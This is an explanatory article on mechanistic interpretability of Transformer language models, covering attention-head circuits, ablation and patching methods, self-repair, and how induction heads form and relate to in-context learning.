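# Induction heads, successor heads and attention sinks in Transformer language models

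## Attention heads and how their roles are tested

Researchers have repeatedly found induction heads, successor heads and attention sinks in Transformer language models, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI assistants. All three involve attention heads, small units that work in parallel and move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head continues a repeated sequence the way it went last time. A successor head maps an item in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that draws a large share of many heads' attention regardless of its meaning. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability. It often aims to find a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a part of the model's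 computational graph, made up of some components and the connections that carry information between them.

### From text to a prediction

A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position, the model outputs a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives 10.8. If the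 loss on a token rises by 0.4 nats, the probability the model gave to that token has fallen by about a third.

Between input and output the model keeps a running vector at every token position, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that vocabulary entry), and each layer adds to it twice, first through an attention block and then through an MLP block, a small feed-forward network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update for the Llama models as

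$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

where $H_i$ holds the vectors for all positions, $F_i$ is the $i$-th block, and RMSNorm rescales each vector to a standard length before the block reads it. Every block only adds. So the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of everything that any head or MLP wrote along the way, and after one last rescaling an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns it into logits.

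MLP blocks process each position separately, so only attention carries information between positions. A causal mask hides all later positions from each token, so information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in parallel, and without the mask it could copy the answer from the next position.

### Inside one head

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Take one head at position $i$, and write $x_j$ for the rescaled residual-stream vector at position $j$. Three learned matrices give a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the current position and, for every visible position, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The rest is three steps:

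$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query matches a key. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the head averages the values with those weights. Finally, $W_O$ maps the average from the head's smaller space into the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the head's space has $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ dimensions and the residual stream has 768.

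Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. If three positions are visible and their scores are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If nothing matches the query and all three scores are −5, each weight is one third, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

When the value vector at a position is close to zero, a head can attend there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) noticed that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position in this way. They therefore plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, which shows how much a head moves from each position as well as where it attends. The first position is an obvious candidate for a resting position, since it is the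 only one that every other position can attend to. In many models, the first token is always the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which has no meaning of its own.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

Substituting the definitions into the equations makes the queries, keys and values disappear:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

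The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the core of the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. In Llama and other models with rotary position embeddings, a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens sits between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$. The product $W_O W_V$ is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from the tokens it attends to. Multiplying in the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table over the vocabulary. An entry of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, is the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. A head that copies has large entries on the diagonal of this table, and one that maps each weekday to the next has a large entry from "Monday" to "Tuesday".

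The split between where a head attends and what it writes makes some wrong predictions more likely, as Elhage and colleagues found in the weights of one-layer Transformers. A head can attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind", and it can attend from "at" back to "keep" and raise the logit of "bay". But what the head writes depends only on the token it attends to, so it also raises "bay" after "keep in" and "mind" after "keep at".

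Heads in different layers can work together, or compose, because a later head reads a residual stream that earlier heads have written to. In Q-composition an earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, in K-composition it enters the keys, and in V-composition it enters the values. The first two change where the later head attends. For instance, an early head can copy each token's identity one position forward, so that a later head can find positions by the token just before them. Induction heads work this way. V-composition only chains two movements of information, and the pair acts like a single "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns.

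### Evidence from patterns, weights and training

The easiest way to study a head is to run text through the model and plot where the head attends. The plot shows where information could have come from, but not what the head moved or whether anything later used it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a Transformer for tabular data, describes two heads in the first layer that concentrate their attention about equally sharply. Removing one of them has a large effect, while removing the other has almost none.

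Reading a head's weights avoids dependence on the choice of text. To find copying heads, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the full OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, and by this test 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. This summary statistic can fail, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues may still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to. The table is also large, with about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. In a deep model, the head's input is no longer a plain embedding because MLPs have written to the residual stream, and MLPs are nonlinear, so their effect can't be calculated by multiplying the weight matrices together.

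Researchers can repeat any such measurement on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. If a type of head appears just as some ability improves, the two may be connected, though many other things change at the same time. Intervening during training gives firmer evidence. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) describes experiments that clamp chosen steps of the heads' computation while a small network learns, to see whether the usual sudden drop in loss still occurs.

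### Removing or replacing a head's output

Ablation means removing a head and measuring what the model loses. A researcher replaces the head's output with zeros (zero ablation), with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or with its output on some unrelated text (resample ablation). Zeros are the crudest choice, because later layers may never have received such an input in training. The choice of replacement sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut the score by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the noise. Removing five random heads cut it by about 6%.

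Ablation results can also be wrong because of a coding error. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing ablation code for GPT-2 small and found that it zeroed a slice of the attention block's output. By that point $W_O$ has already mixed all twelve heads together, so the slice does not correspond to any single head. On a task of completing a repeated four-word sequence, Huang compared this with a correct ablation, which zeroes the head's values before $W_O$. The two sets of results were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

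GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying sequences right, so accuracy was a poor measure of damage from ablation, and Huang measured log-probability instead. Huang picked the top five heads on half the examples and tested them on the other half, where removing one of them lowered log-probability by 0.41 nats on average, against 0.03 for randomly drawn heads. This effect is solid, but it may not be specific to copying. The same heads also mattered for an unrelated arithmetic task, and the difference between the tasks did not clearly exceed that for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and they plausibly supply something basic that many later computations need. If so, ablation has found heads the task depends on without finding the ones that do the copying.

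Activation patching is more targeted. In the example of Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and on "The Louvre is in", then copies a single component's output from one run into the other. Both prompts are English and both ask for a location, so any change in the answer traces to the landmark. The direction of copying matters:

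- Noising copies from the altered prompt into the original one, and shows which components the behaviour needs.
- Denoising copies from the original into the altered one, and shows which components are enough to restore it.

Noising and denoising can give different results. If a behaviour requires two heads, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either head is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising one has no effect. Path patching lets a head's copied output reach only one chosen later component, which tests whether the two heads compose.

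Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer to score the result by logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But logit difference can mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric and of how to corrupt the prompt could change which components seemed to matter.

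### Direct effects, indirect effects and compensation

A head can affect a prediction directly, through the output it sends down the residual stream to the unembedding, and indirectly, through later heads and MLPs that use that output. Ablation measures the total effect. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect, by taking the vector the head wrote, applying the final rescaling from the intact run, and multiplying by $W_U$ to get the contribution to the logit of the token in question. A head that acts only through later heads and MLPs may score near zero on this measure. So will any head's output at an earlier position, since it can affect the current prediction only through another head.

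McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts. For most layers, ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect suggested, even though ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs that had been lowering the leading answer's logit lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

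Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw the same thing with single heads on ordinary text. They give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but whose removal costs only 0.2, so that the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Some of this is almost bookkeeping. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual-stream vector, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains:

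$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With a correct-token logit of 15 and a ratio of only 1.02, the first term is +0.3, which is enough by itself to produce the gap in the example. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this change in scaling. The rest varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation.

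In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that some later components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation removes this opposition rather than switching anything on. They tested this on a true-or-false task in four models by scaling a signal in steps from full strength ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral (0) to fully inverted (−1). A later component's contribution followed a straight line, $\text{own} + \gamma\lambda$, where a negative $\gamma$ marks a "counterweight". A component that switched on only after damage would have shown a bend. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The evidence comes from one narrow task and seven heads in a known GPT-2 circuit. Rushing and Nanda sampled a million tokens of general text, so the explanation may well not cover all the noise they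 found. It also implies that zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of signal, and that the amount varies with the prompt. Two studies that ablate the same head in different ways can therefore report quite different effects.

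## The induction head in two-layer models (2021)

MLP blocks are the main obstacle to reading what a Transformer does from its weights, so Elhage and colleagues trained models without any. These had zero, one or two attention layers, mostly with 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer, and a context of 2,048 tokens. Apart from the rescaling of the residual stream, the logits in such a model are a linear function of the input tokens once the attention weights are fixed. A researcher can therefore multiply out the network into a sum of paths from input to output and examine each path separately.

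### What zero and one layers can learn

A zero-layer model embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from $W_U W_E$ alone. It cannot use earlier tokens, so at best it learns bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Deeper models keep this direct path and add to it.

One attention layer adds a term for every head. Let $t_j$ be a vector with a one in the slot for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $W_{OV}$ be short for $W_O W_V$. The logits at position $i$ are then

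$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

Each term in the double sum links three tokens. The current token and an earlier source token determine the attention score, and the source token determines which next tokens become more likely. Elhage and colleagues call such a combination a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can come between the source and the other two tokens. In one example from their models, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

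Many of the largest entries involve copying. The tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but it splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph", for example after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". The model had to learn that particular combination of tokens in training, although the result looks like continuing a repeated word. In general, these heads attend from the current token to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, and the training data determine what is plausible. They are little help when a text repeats a pair of tokens that the model never saw together in training.

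### Why copying a new pair takes two layers

Suppose a text contains [A][B] and, later, [A] again. A head at the second A could usefully attend to the earlier A or to B. The earlier A is easy to find, since a QK circuit can match identical tokens, but the value there contains only A. The head can therefore raise the logits of tokens that usually go with A, but it has no information that B came next in this text. The position of B has the right value, but its key contains only B and perhaps its position, with nothing to indicate that A came just before. A head that always attends a fixed distance back would find B only if every repeat came at that distance. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, likewise explain that two layers are needed because B and the second A initially share no information.

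Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their task, the model must output, for every token in a sequence of length $n$, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. A one-layer model with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision can solve the task only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer model can solve it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and with precision that grows only logarithmically with $n$.

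In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, split the input between them. The input is a list of $k$ pairs followed by a question mark. Each pair ends in an arbitrary bit, and exactly one pair begins with a question mark, so the correct output is the bit in that pair. Alice knows all the bits, and Bob knows which pair has the question mark. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, she must send him all $k$. An attention head computes a weighted average, and Alice's share of it fits into one vector and one number. If a one-layer model solves the task, she can instead send those for each head, about $hmp$ bits in total, and Bob can work out the answer. So $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$.

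This bound doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at the size Elhage and colleagues used. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is about 147,000, far more than a 2,048-token context requires. The theorem does show that such a solution would have to pack the whole context into the heads' outputs, which is a very inefficient way to copy one token. In practice, Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models had no induction heads, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on this kind of task.

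### The circuit step by step

With two layers, a head in the first layer can supply the missing information. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, one first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two back. Several second-layer heads used its output. On the sequence [A][B] ... [A], the circuit works as follows:

1. The previous-token head attends from B to the A just before it and copies A's identity into the residual stream at B. It writes to a different subspace from the one that holds B itself, so the position now carries both "B" and "preceded by A".
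2. At the second A, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A.
3. Its keys read the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, which is K-composition. Each key therefore represents the token before its position, and the key at B matches the query.
4. The induction head attends to B, and its OV circuit copies what it finds there, raising the logit of B.

B's own identity plays almost no part in the matching. It matters only in the last step, when the head copies it.

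The previous-token head can work from positions alone. In these models, a position $n$ enters the queries and keys as pairs of coordinates $(\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$, each a point on a circle. Moving back one token rotates each point by $-\alpha$. If $W_Q^\top W_K$ includes that rotation, each pair contributes $\cos(\alpha(i-1-j))$ to the score between positions $i$ and $j$. This contribution is largest at $j = i-1$, and summing over several frequencies $\alpha$ suppresses the other peaks.

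The circuit compares tokens with each other and needs no table of likely pairs, so it should work on any tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this by drawing tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeating the sequence three times. Ordinary language statistics could not help, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by this behaviour on repeated random tokens, whatever circuit produces it.

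### A worked example

Suppose the query comes from the last A in the four-token sequence BOS A B A, and that a match between the query and a preceding token scores 5 and anything else scores 0.

| Position | Token | Token copied in by the previous-token head | Score | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | BOS | BOS (it can only attend to itself) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | BOS | 0 | 0.007 |
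| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 | 0.007 |

In the softmax, B gets $e^5 = 148.4$ and each of the other three positions gets 1. The total is 151.4, and B's share is 148.4/151.4 = 0.98.

Suppose the OV circuit raises a token's own logit by 4 at full attention and leaves other logits unchanged. The head then adds $0.98 \times 4 = 3.92$ to the logit of B and about 0.05 to the logit of A. If the rest of the model gave B a probability of 1%, the odds on B rise about 50-fold, from 1:99 to roughly 50:99, or a probability of 34%. The loss on B falls from 4.6 nats to 1.1.

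A score of 5 is enough here only because the sequence is so short. In a context of 500 tokens with a single match, B would get 148.4/647.4, or 23% of the attention, and would need a score of about 10 to get back to 98%. Attention is also divided if A has occurred twice with different continuations. In BOS A B A C A, the positions of B and C both score 5, and each gets about 49% of the attention. The simple circuit raises both continuations equally, but in the task that Sanford and colleagues define, only the most recent one is correct.

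When there was no match, Elhage and colleagues found that their induction heads attended to the BOS token and did nothing. If all four scores in the example were 0, the head would instead spread its attention evenly and copy a bit of everything. A constant score of 3 for BOS would be enough to prevent this. Without a match, BOS then gets $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or 87% of the attention. With a match at B, B gets 87% and BOS keeps only 12%.

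### The matching term and the eigenvalue test

To check that the weights implement this, Elhage and colleagues expanded the second layer's attention scores in the same way as the logits. A second-layer head computes both its queries and its keys from a token's embedding plus the first-layer heads' output. Multiplying out the score therefore gives four kinds of term, in which first-layer output appears on neither side, on the query side only (Q-composition), on the key side only (K-composition), or on both sides.

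For an induction head the important term is the K-composition with the previous-token head. If that head attends perfectly to the previous position, the term is, up to the usual scaling,

$$t_i^\top\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

where $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}$ is the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ of the induction head. The table $W$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the score that results when one token is the current one and the other comes just before position $j$. Olsson and colleagues write the whole term as

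$$\text{Id} \otimes h_{\text{prev}} \otimes W$$

The symbol $\otimes$ separates what happens to the positions from what happens to the tokens. The identity, $\text{Id}$, means that the query-side information stays where it is. $h_{\text{prev}}$ means that the previous-token head has moved the key-side information one position forward. $W$ then compares the query-side information with the key-side information.

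An induction head should have a $W$ that matches each token with itself and an OV circuit that copies each token to itself. Elhage and colleagues tested both for positive eigenvalues, as they had done to find the copying heads in their one-layer model. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex. Finding the eigenvalues takes less computation than the size of the table suggests, because every product passes through a head's 64-dimensional space. Since $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, these can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix instead of one with 50,000 rows and columns.

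Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were on the two tests. All the induction heads fell in the corner where both are strongly positive. They argue that this result is not circular, even though they had picked out these heads by their large K-composition, because a large interaction could also have had negative eigenvalues and nothing in the selection favoured copying in the OV circuit. That seems right, although positive eigenvalues show matching and copying only on average.

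The circuit is even easier to see in the weights of a model trained by Muşat and colleagues. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and its synthetic task is to read pairs of items and labels, then give the label of a repeated item. There were only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so they could display the weight tables in full. In the first layer, the large entries of the position table lie just below the diagonal, so each position attends to the one before. The second layer has a diagonal linking the current token to the token that the first layer retrieved. The output layer has another diagonal, which turns the token retrieved by the second layer into the prediction. The weights contain little else apart from some noise from training.

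### How much the simple circuit explains

Models trained on natural text are messier. Elhage and colleagues originally reported that their two-layer model had only one significant kind of composition, K-composition with a single previous-token head. They later found a bug in the code for the diagram showing this. To save time, the code moved matrices from one end of a product to the other, which preserves eigenvalues but not the norm they wanted to measure. The resulting number was especially sensitive to the induction circuit and filtered out most other composition. The corrected diagram still shows the dependence on the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug doesn't undermine the answer about circularity, because a matrix and its negative have the same norm, so the norm couldn't have selected for positive eigenvalues.

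V-composition seems to matter little in this model. Elhage and colleagues tested this by recording all attention patterns, forcing the model to reuse them, and removing every path that goes through more than one head's OV circuit. The loss changed only slightly. The test preserves the effects of Q- and K-composition because the recorded patterns contain them.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the whole account by intervention. It used a different two-layer attention-only model, with 8 heads per layer and two induction heads in total. The test texts ended in tokens after which induction tends to help. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then restored only the information that the simple circuit uses and took everything else from the unrelated text. If the simple circuit were a complete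 explanation, this would bring the loss back to 0.160.

It recovered 35% of the difference. The researchers then added more of the model's computation in stages, and also tested the queries, keys and values separately:

| What the induction heads receive | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple circuit only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
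| Plus information from the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus the true outputs of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The queries account for much of the shortfall. In the simple circuit, the query comes straight from the current token's embedding. But several first-layer heads attend largely to the current token, or to earlier copies of it, and write a transformed version of it into the residual stream. The induction heads' query weights evidently use this version too. In a final variant, the researchers treated the three heads in the last row as always attending to the current token, but only when computing the queries. The queries still recovered 97%, and everything together 86%. So a good part of what the simple circuit leaves out is a second encoding of the same token.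 Some of the rest probably comes from matching longer stretches of text, where a repeat of two or three tokens counts for more than a repeat of one.

The 35% therefore isn't strong evidence against the basic mechanism, but it does mean the minimal circuit is a poor quantitative model of what these particular heads compute. The researchers also warn that their percentages aren't true fractions and can go above 100 or below zero.

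There is less evidence of this kind for larger models, though *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing the previous-token heads from two models with a billion parameters reduced their accuracy on synthetic induction from only 4% and 1% to zero.

### Shifting positions instead of tokens

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another way to build an induction head. The earlier head copies a position, and the induction head moves it one step forward. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls the earlier head a duplicate-token head because it attends to previous copies of the current token.

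In the sequence BOS A B A, with positions numbered from 0, the duplicate-token head at position 3 attends to the A at position 1. Its OV circuit copies the vector for "position 1" into the residual stream at position 3. The induction head reads this vector into its query (Q-composition) and rotates it forward by one step. The query now matches the key at position 2, where B is, and the head copies B as before. The key at B only has to encode B's own position, whereas in the previous-token circuit it carries information about A.

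In a set of exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which Elhage and colleagues published their work, readers write out the weights for this version by hand. The rotation is the same as a previous-token head's, but in the opposite direction. The current token always matches itself perfectly, so the duplicate-token head also needs a term that lowers the score of the current position. If A has occurred twice before, the duplicate-token head writes the average of two position vectors, and the induction head's query matches each of the two following positions at about half strength, whereas both would get the full score with the previous-token circuit.

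This mechanism works only if a head can copy positions, so position information must reach the values as well as the queries and keys. GPT-2 meets this condition because it adds a learned position vector to each token embedding at the start, and so does the original Transformer, which adds sine and cosine waves instead. The models of Elhage and colleagues don't meet it, because they add the waves just before computing queries and keys, so the residual stream never contains them. Rotary position embeddings also act only on queries and keys. The previous-token circuit works with all of these encodings, since its first head uses position only to determine where it attends and then copies a token.

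A model with no positional encoding must compute token positions before it can identify the previous token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a three-layer construction for doing this. The first layer uses the BOS token to recover each token's absolute position, the second contains the previous-token head, and the third contains the induction head. The construction proves that three layers are enough, but not that training would produce it.

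Even where copying positions is possible, a model may not learn to do it. The illustrated guide *Induction heads* says the version with Q-composition seems to form less easily. For example, the small model of Muşat and colleagues adds position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, so it could have used either mechanism, but it learned the one with a previous-token head.

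## The case that induction heads drive in-context learning (2022)

Elhage and colleagues had worked out the induction circuit only in very small models without MLPs. In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues, from the same group at the AI company Anthropic, argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in Transformer language models of any size. In-context learning means that a model predicts better because of information in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

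Olsson and colleagues drew their evidence from 34 models, each trained once, and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. Six larger models ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40 layers. Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and rated each one separately for two claims: that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. In the table, a single rating applies to both claims.

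| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Making induction heads easier to form shifts in-context learning too | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Strong for "some", medium for "most" | No data |
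| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | Not rated | Not rated | Plausibility only |
| The known mechanism ought to produce in-context learning | Strong for "some", weak for "most" | Strong for "some" only | Medium for "some" only |
| Large models look like small ones | Not applicable | Not applicable | Analogy only |

### Measuring in-context learning and induction

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two ways. After GPT-3, the term usually meant few-shot learning, where a prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to continue the pattern. Olsson and colleagues instead used an older measure, how much the loss falls from early to late positions in a text. This measure doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but it doesn't isolate any particular ability.

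Olsson and colleagues define the in-context learning score as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over 10,000 texts. By token 50 a model has usually seen enough to recognize the language and the type of document, so the score mostly excludes the improvement that comes from recognizing them. The score is negative when the model predicts the later token better, so they often report its absolute value instead, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reverses the subtraction. An absolute value of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

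They also needed a definition of induction heads that works in models with MLPs, where the weights are hard to read. An induction head, in their definition, has two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that induction suggests will come next.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens matter here because, on ordinary text, the simpler copying heads found in one-layer models can look like induction heads.

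To compute the prefix matching score, they drew 25 random tokens, repeated them four times after a start token, and averaged the attention that a head gave to the positions induction points to. Later researchers kept the test but changed the lengths. For $N$ tokens that appear twice in a row, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

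where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, $N$ is 5 and the second A is at position 6. The first term is its attention to position 2, where the first B is. A perfect head scores 1. Real heads fall along a continuum, so any cut-off is a matter of convention. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, counts every head above 0.3 as an induction head.

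The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much of the head's total increase in logits goes to the token it attends to. In small models without MLPs, both scores agreed well with the eigenvalue tests on the weights. They are also easy to apply to other models. Tom Lieberum used the definition to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly in the middle and later layers. In Anthropic's 24-layer and 40-layer models, most induction heads were in the first half of the network.

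### The abrupt change early in training

In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved mostly during one period of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The size of the in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats before this period, rose to about 0.4 during it, and then stayed there. Before the rise, loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept falling at later tokens.

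The prefix matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window. The training loss also showed a small bump, where it fell more steeply than before or after. Even a small bump reflects a fairly large change because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Learning arithmetic, for instance, would barely affect it. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and they showed neither the bump nor the improvement in in-context learning.

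They also tracked each model's losses on a fixed set of 10,000 tokens and reduced these to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the losses vary most. Each multi-layer model's path through this space turned sharply during the phase change. So the models were improving on different tokens than before, as well as faster on average.

The opening of the first Harry Potter book illustrates which tokens these were. "The Dursleys" appears several times and takes up four tokens, the last of which is "leys". The loss on "leys" fell sharply during the phase change, because the model could now complete the name from its earlier appearance. The loss on "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" rose, because both earlier uses of "Mrs" in the passage come before "Dursley", and the model now predicted the "D" of "Dursley" again. An induction head would be expected to make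 this mistake. Most of the changes in the passage involved repeated tokens, though this is only one passage.

So many models are unlikely to show both changes together by chance, but the changes could have a common cause. Models may learn at this point how to compose layers through the residual stream in general, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues note that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms during the window, and that it would be naive to credit induction heads with all of it.

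The training schedule seems a less likely cause of the phase change, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change. The timing did overlap in the small models. Their phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, according to the more detailed description of their training, and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. A quirk of the original dataset is also an unlikely cause, because small models trained only on books went through the phase change too.

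For the large models, timing is much weaker evidence. The researchers saved the small models about every 50 million tokens, but they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large one, at intervals that doubled. For the four smallest models in that series, the relevant snapshots come at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two quantities that both rise between one snapshot and the next could easily have risen at different times. A later survey by Barez and colleagues also points out that many heads developing gradually can add up to a sudden overall change.

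### Letting a single layer do induction

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. An ordinary induction head needs two layers only because its keys must contain information about the preceding token. They supplied this directly with a "smeared key":

$$\hat{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

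Here $k^h_j$ is the ordinary key of head $h$ at position $j$, and $\alpha^h$ is a learned number for that head. The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha^h$ into a weight between 0 and 1, so each new key is a mixture of the token's own key and the previous token's key. The first token keeps its ordinary key.

In the sequence BOS A B A, the query from the last A might score 5 against an ordinary key for A and 0 against any other. With a weight of 0.1, the smeared key at B is nine-tenths the key of the preceding A, so it scores 4.5. Both As score 0.5, and B gets 95% of the attention. With a weight of 0.5, B and the two As would each score 2.5, and the head would attend to all three equally. Smearing doesn't change the values, so a head that attends to B still copies B.

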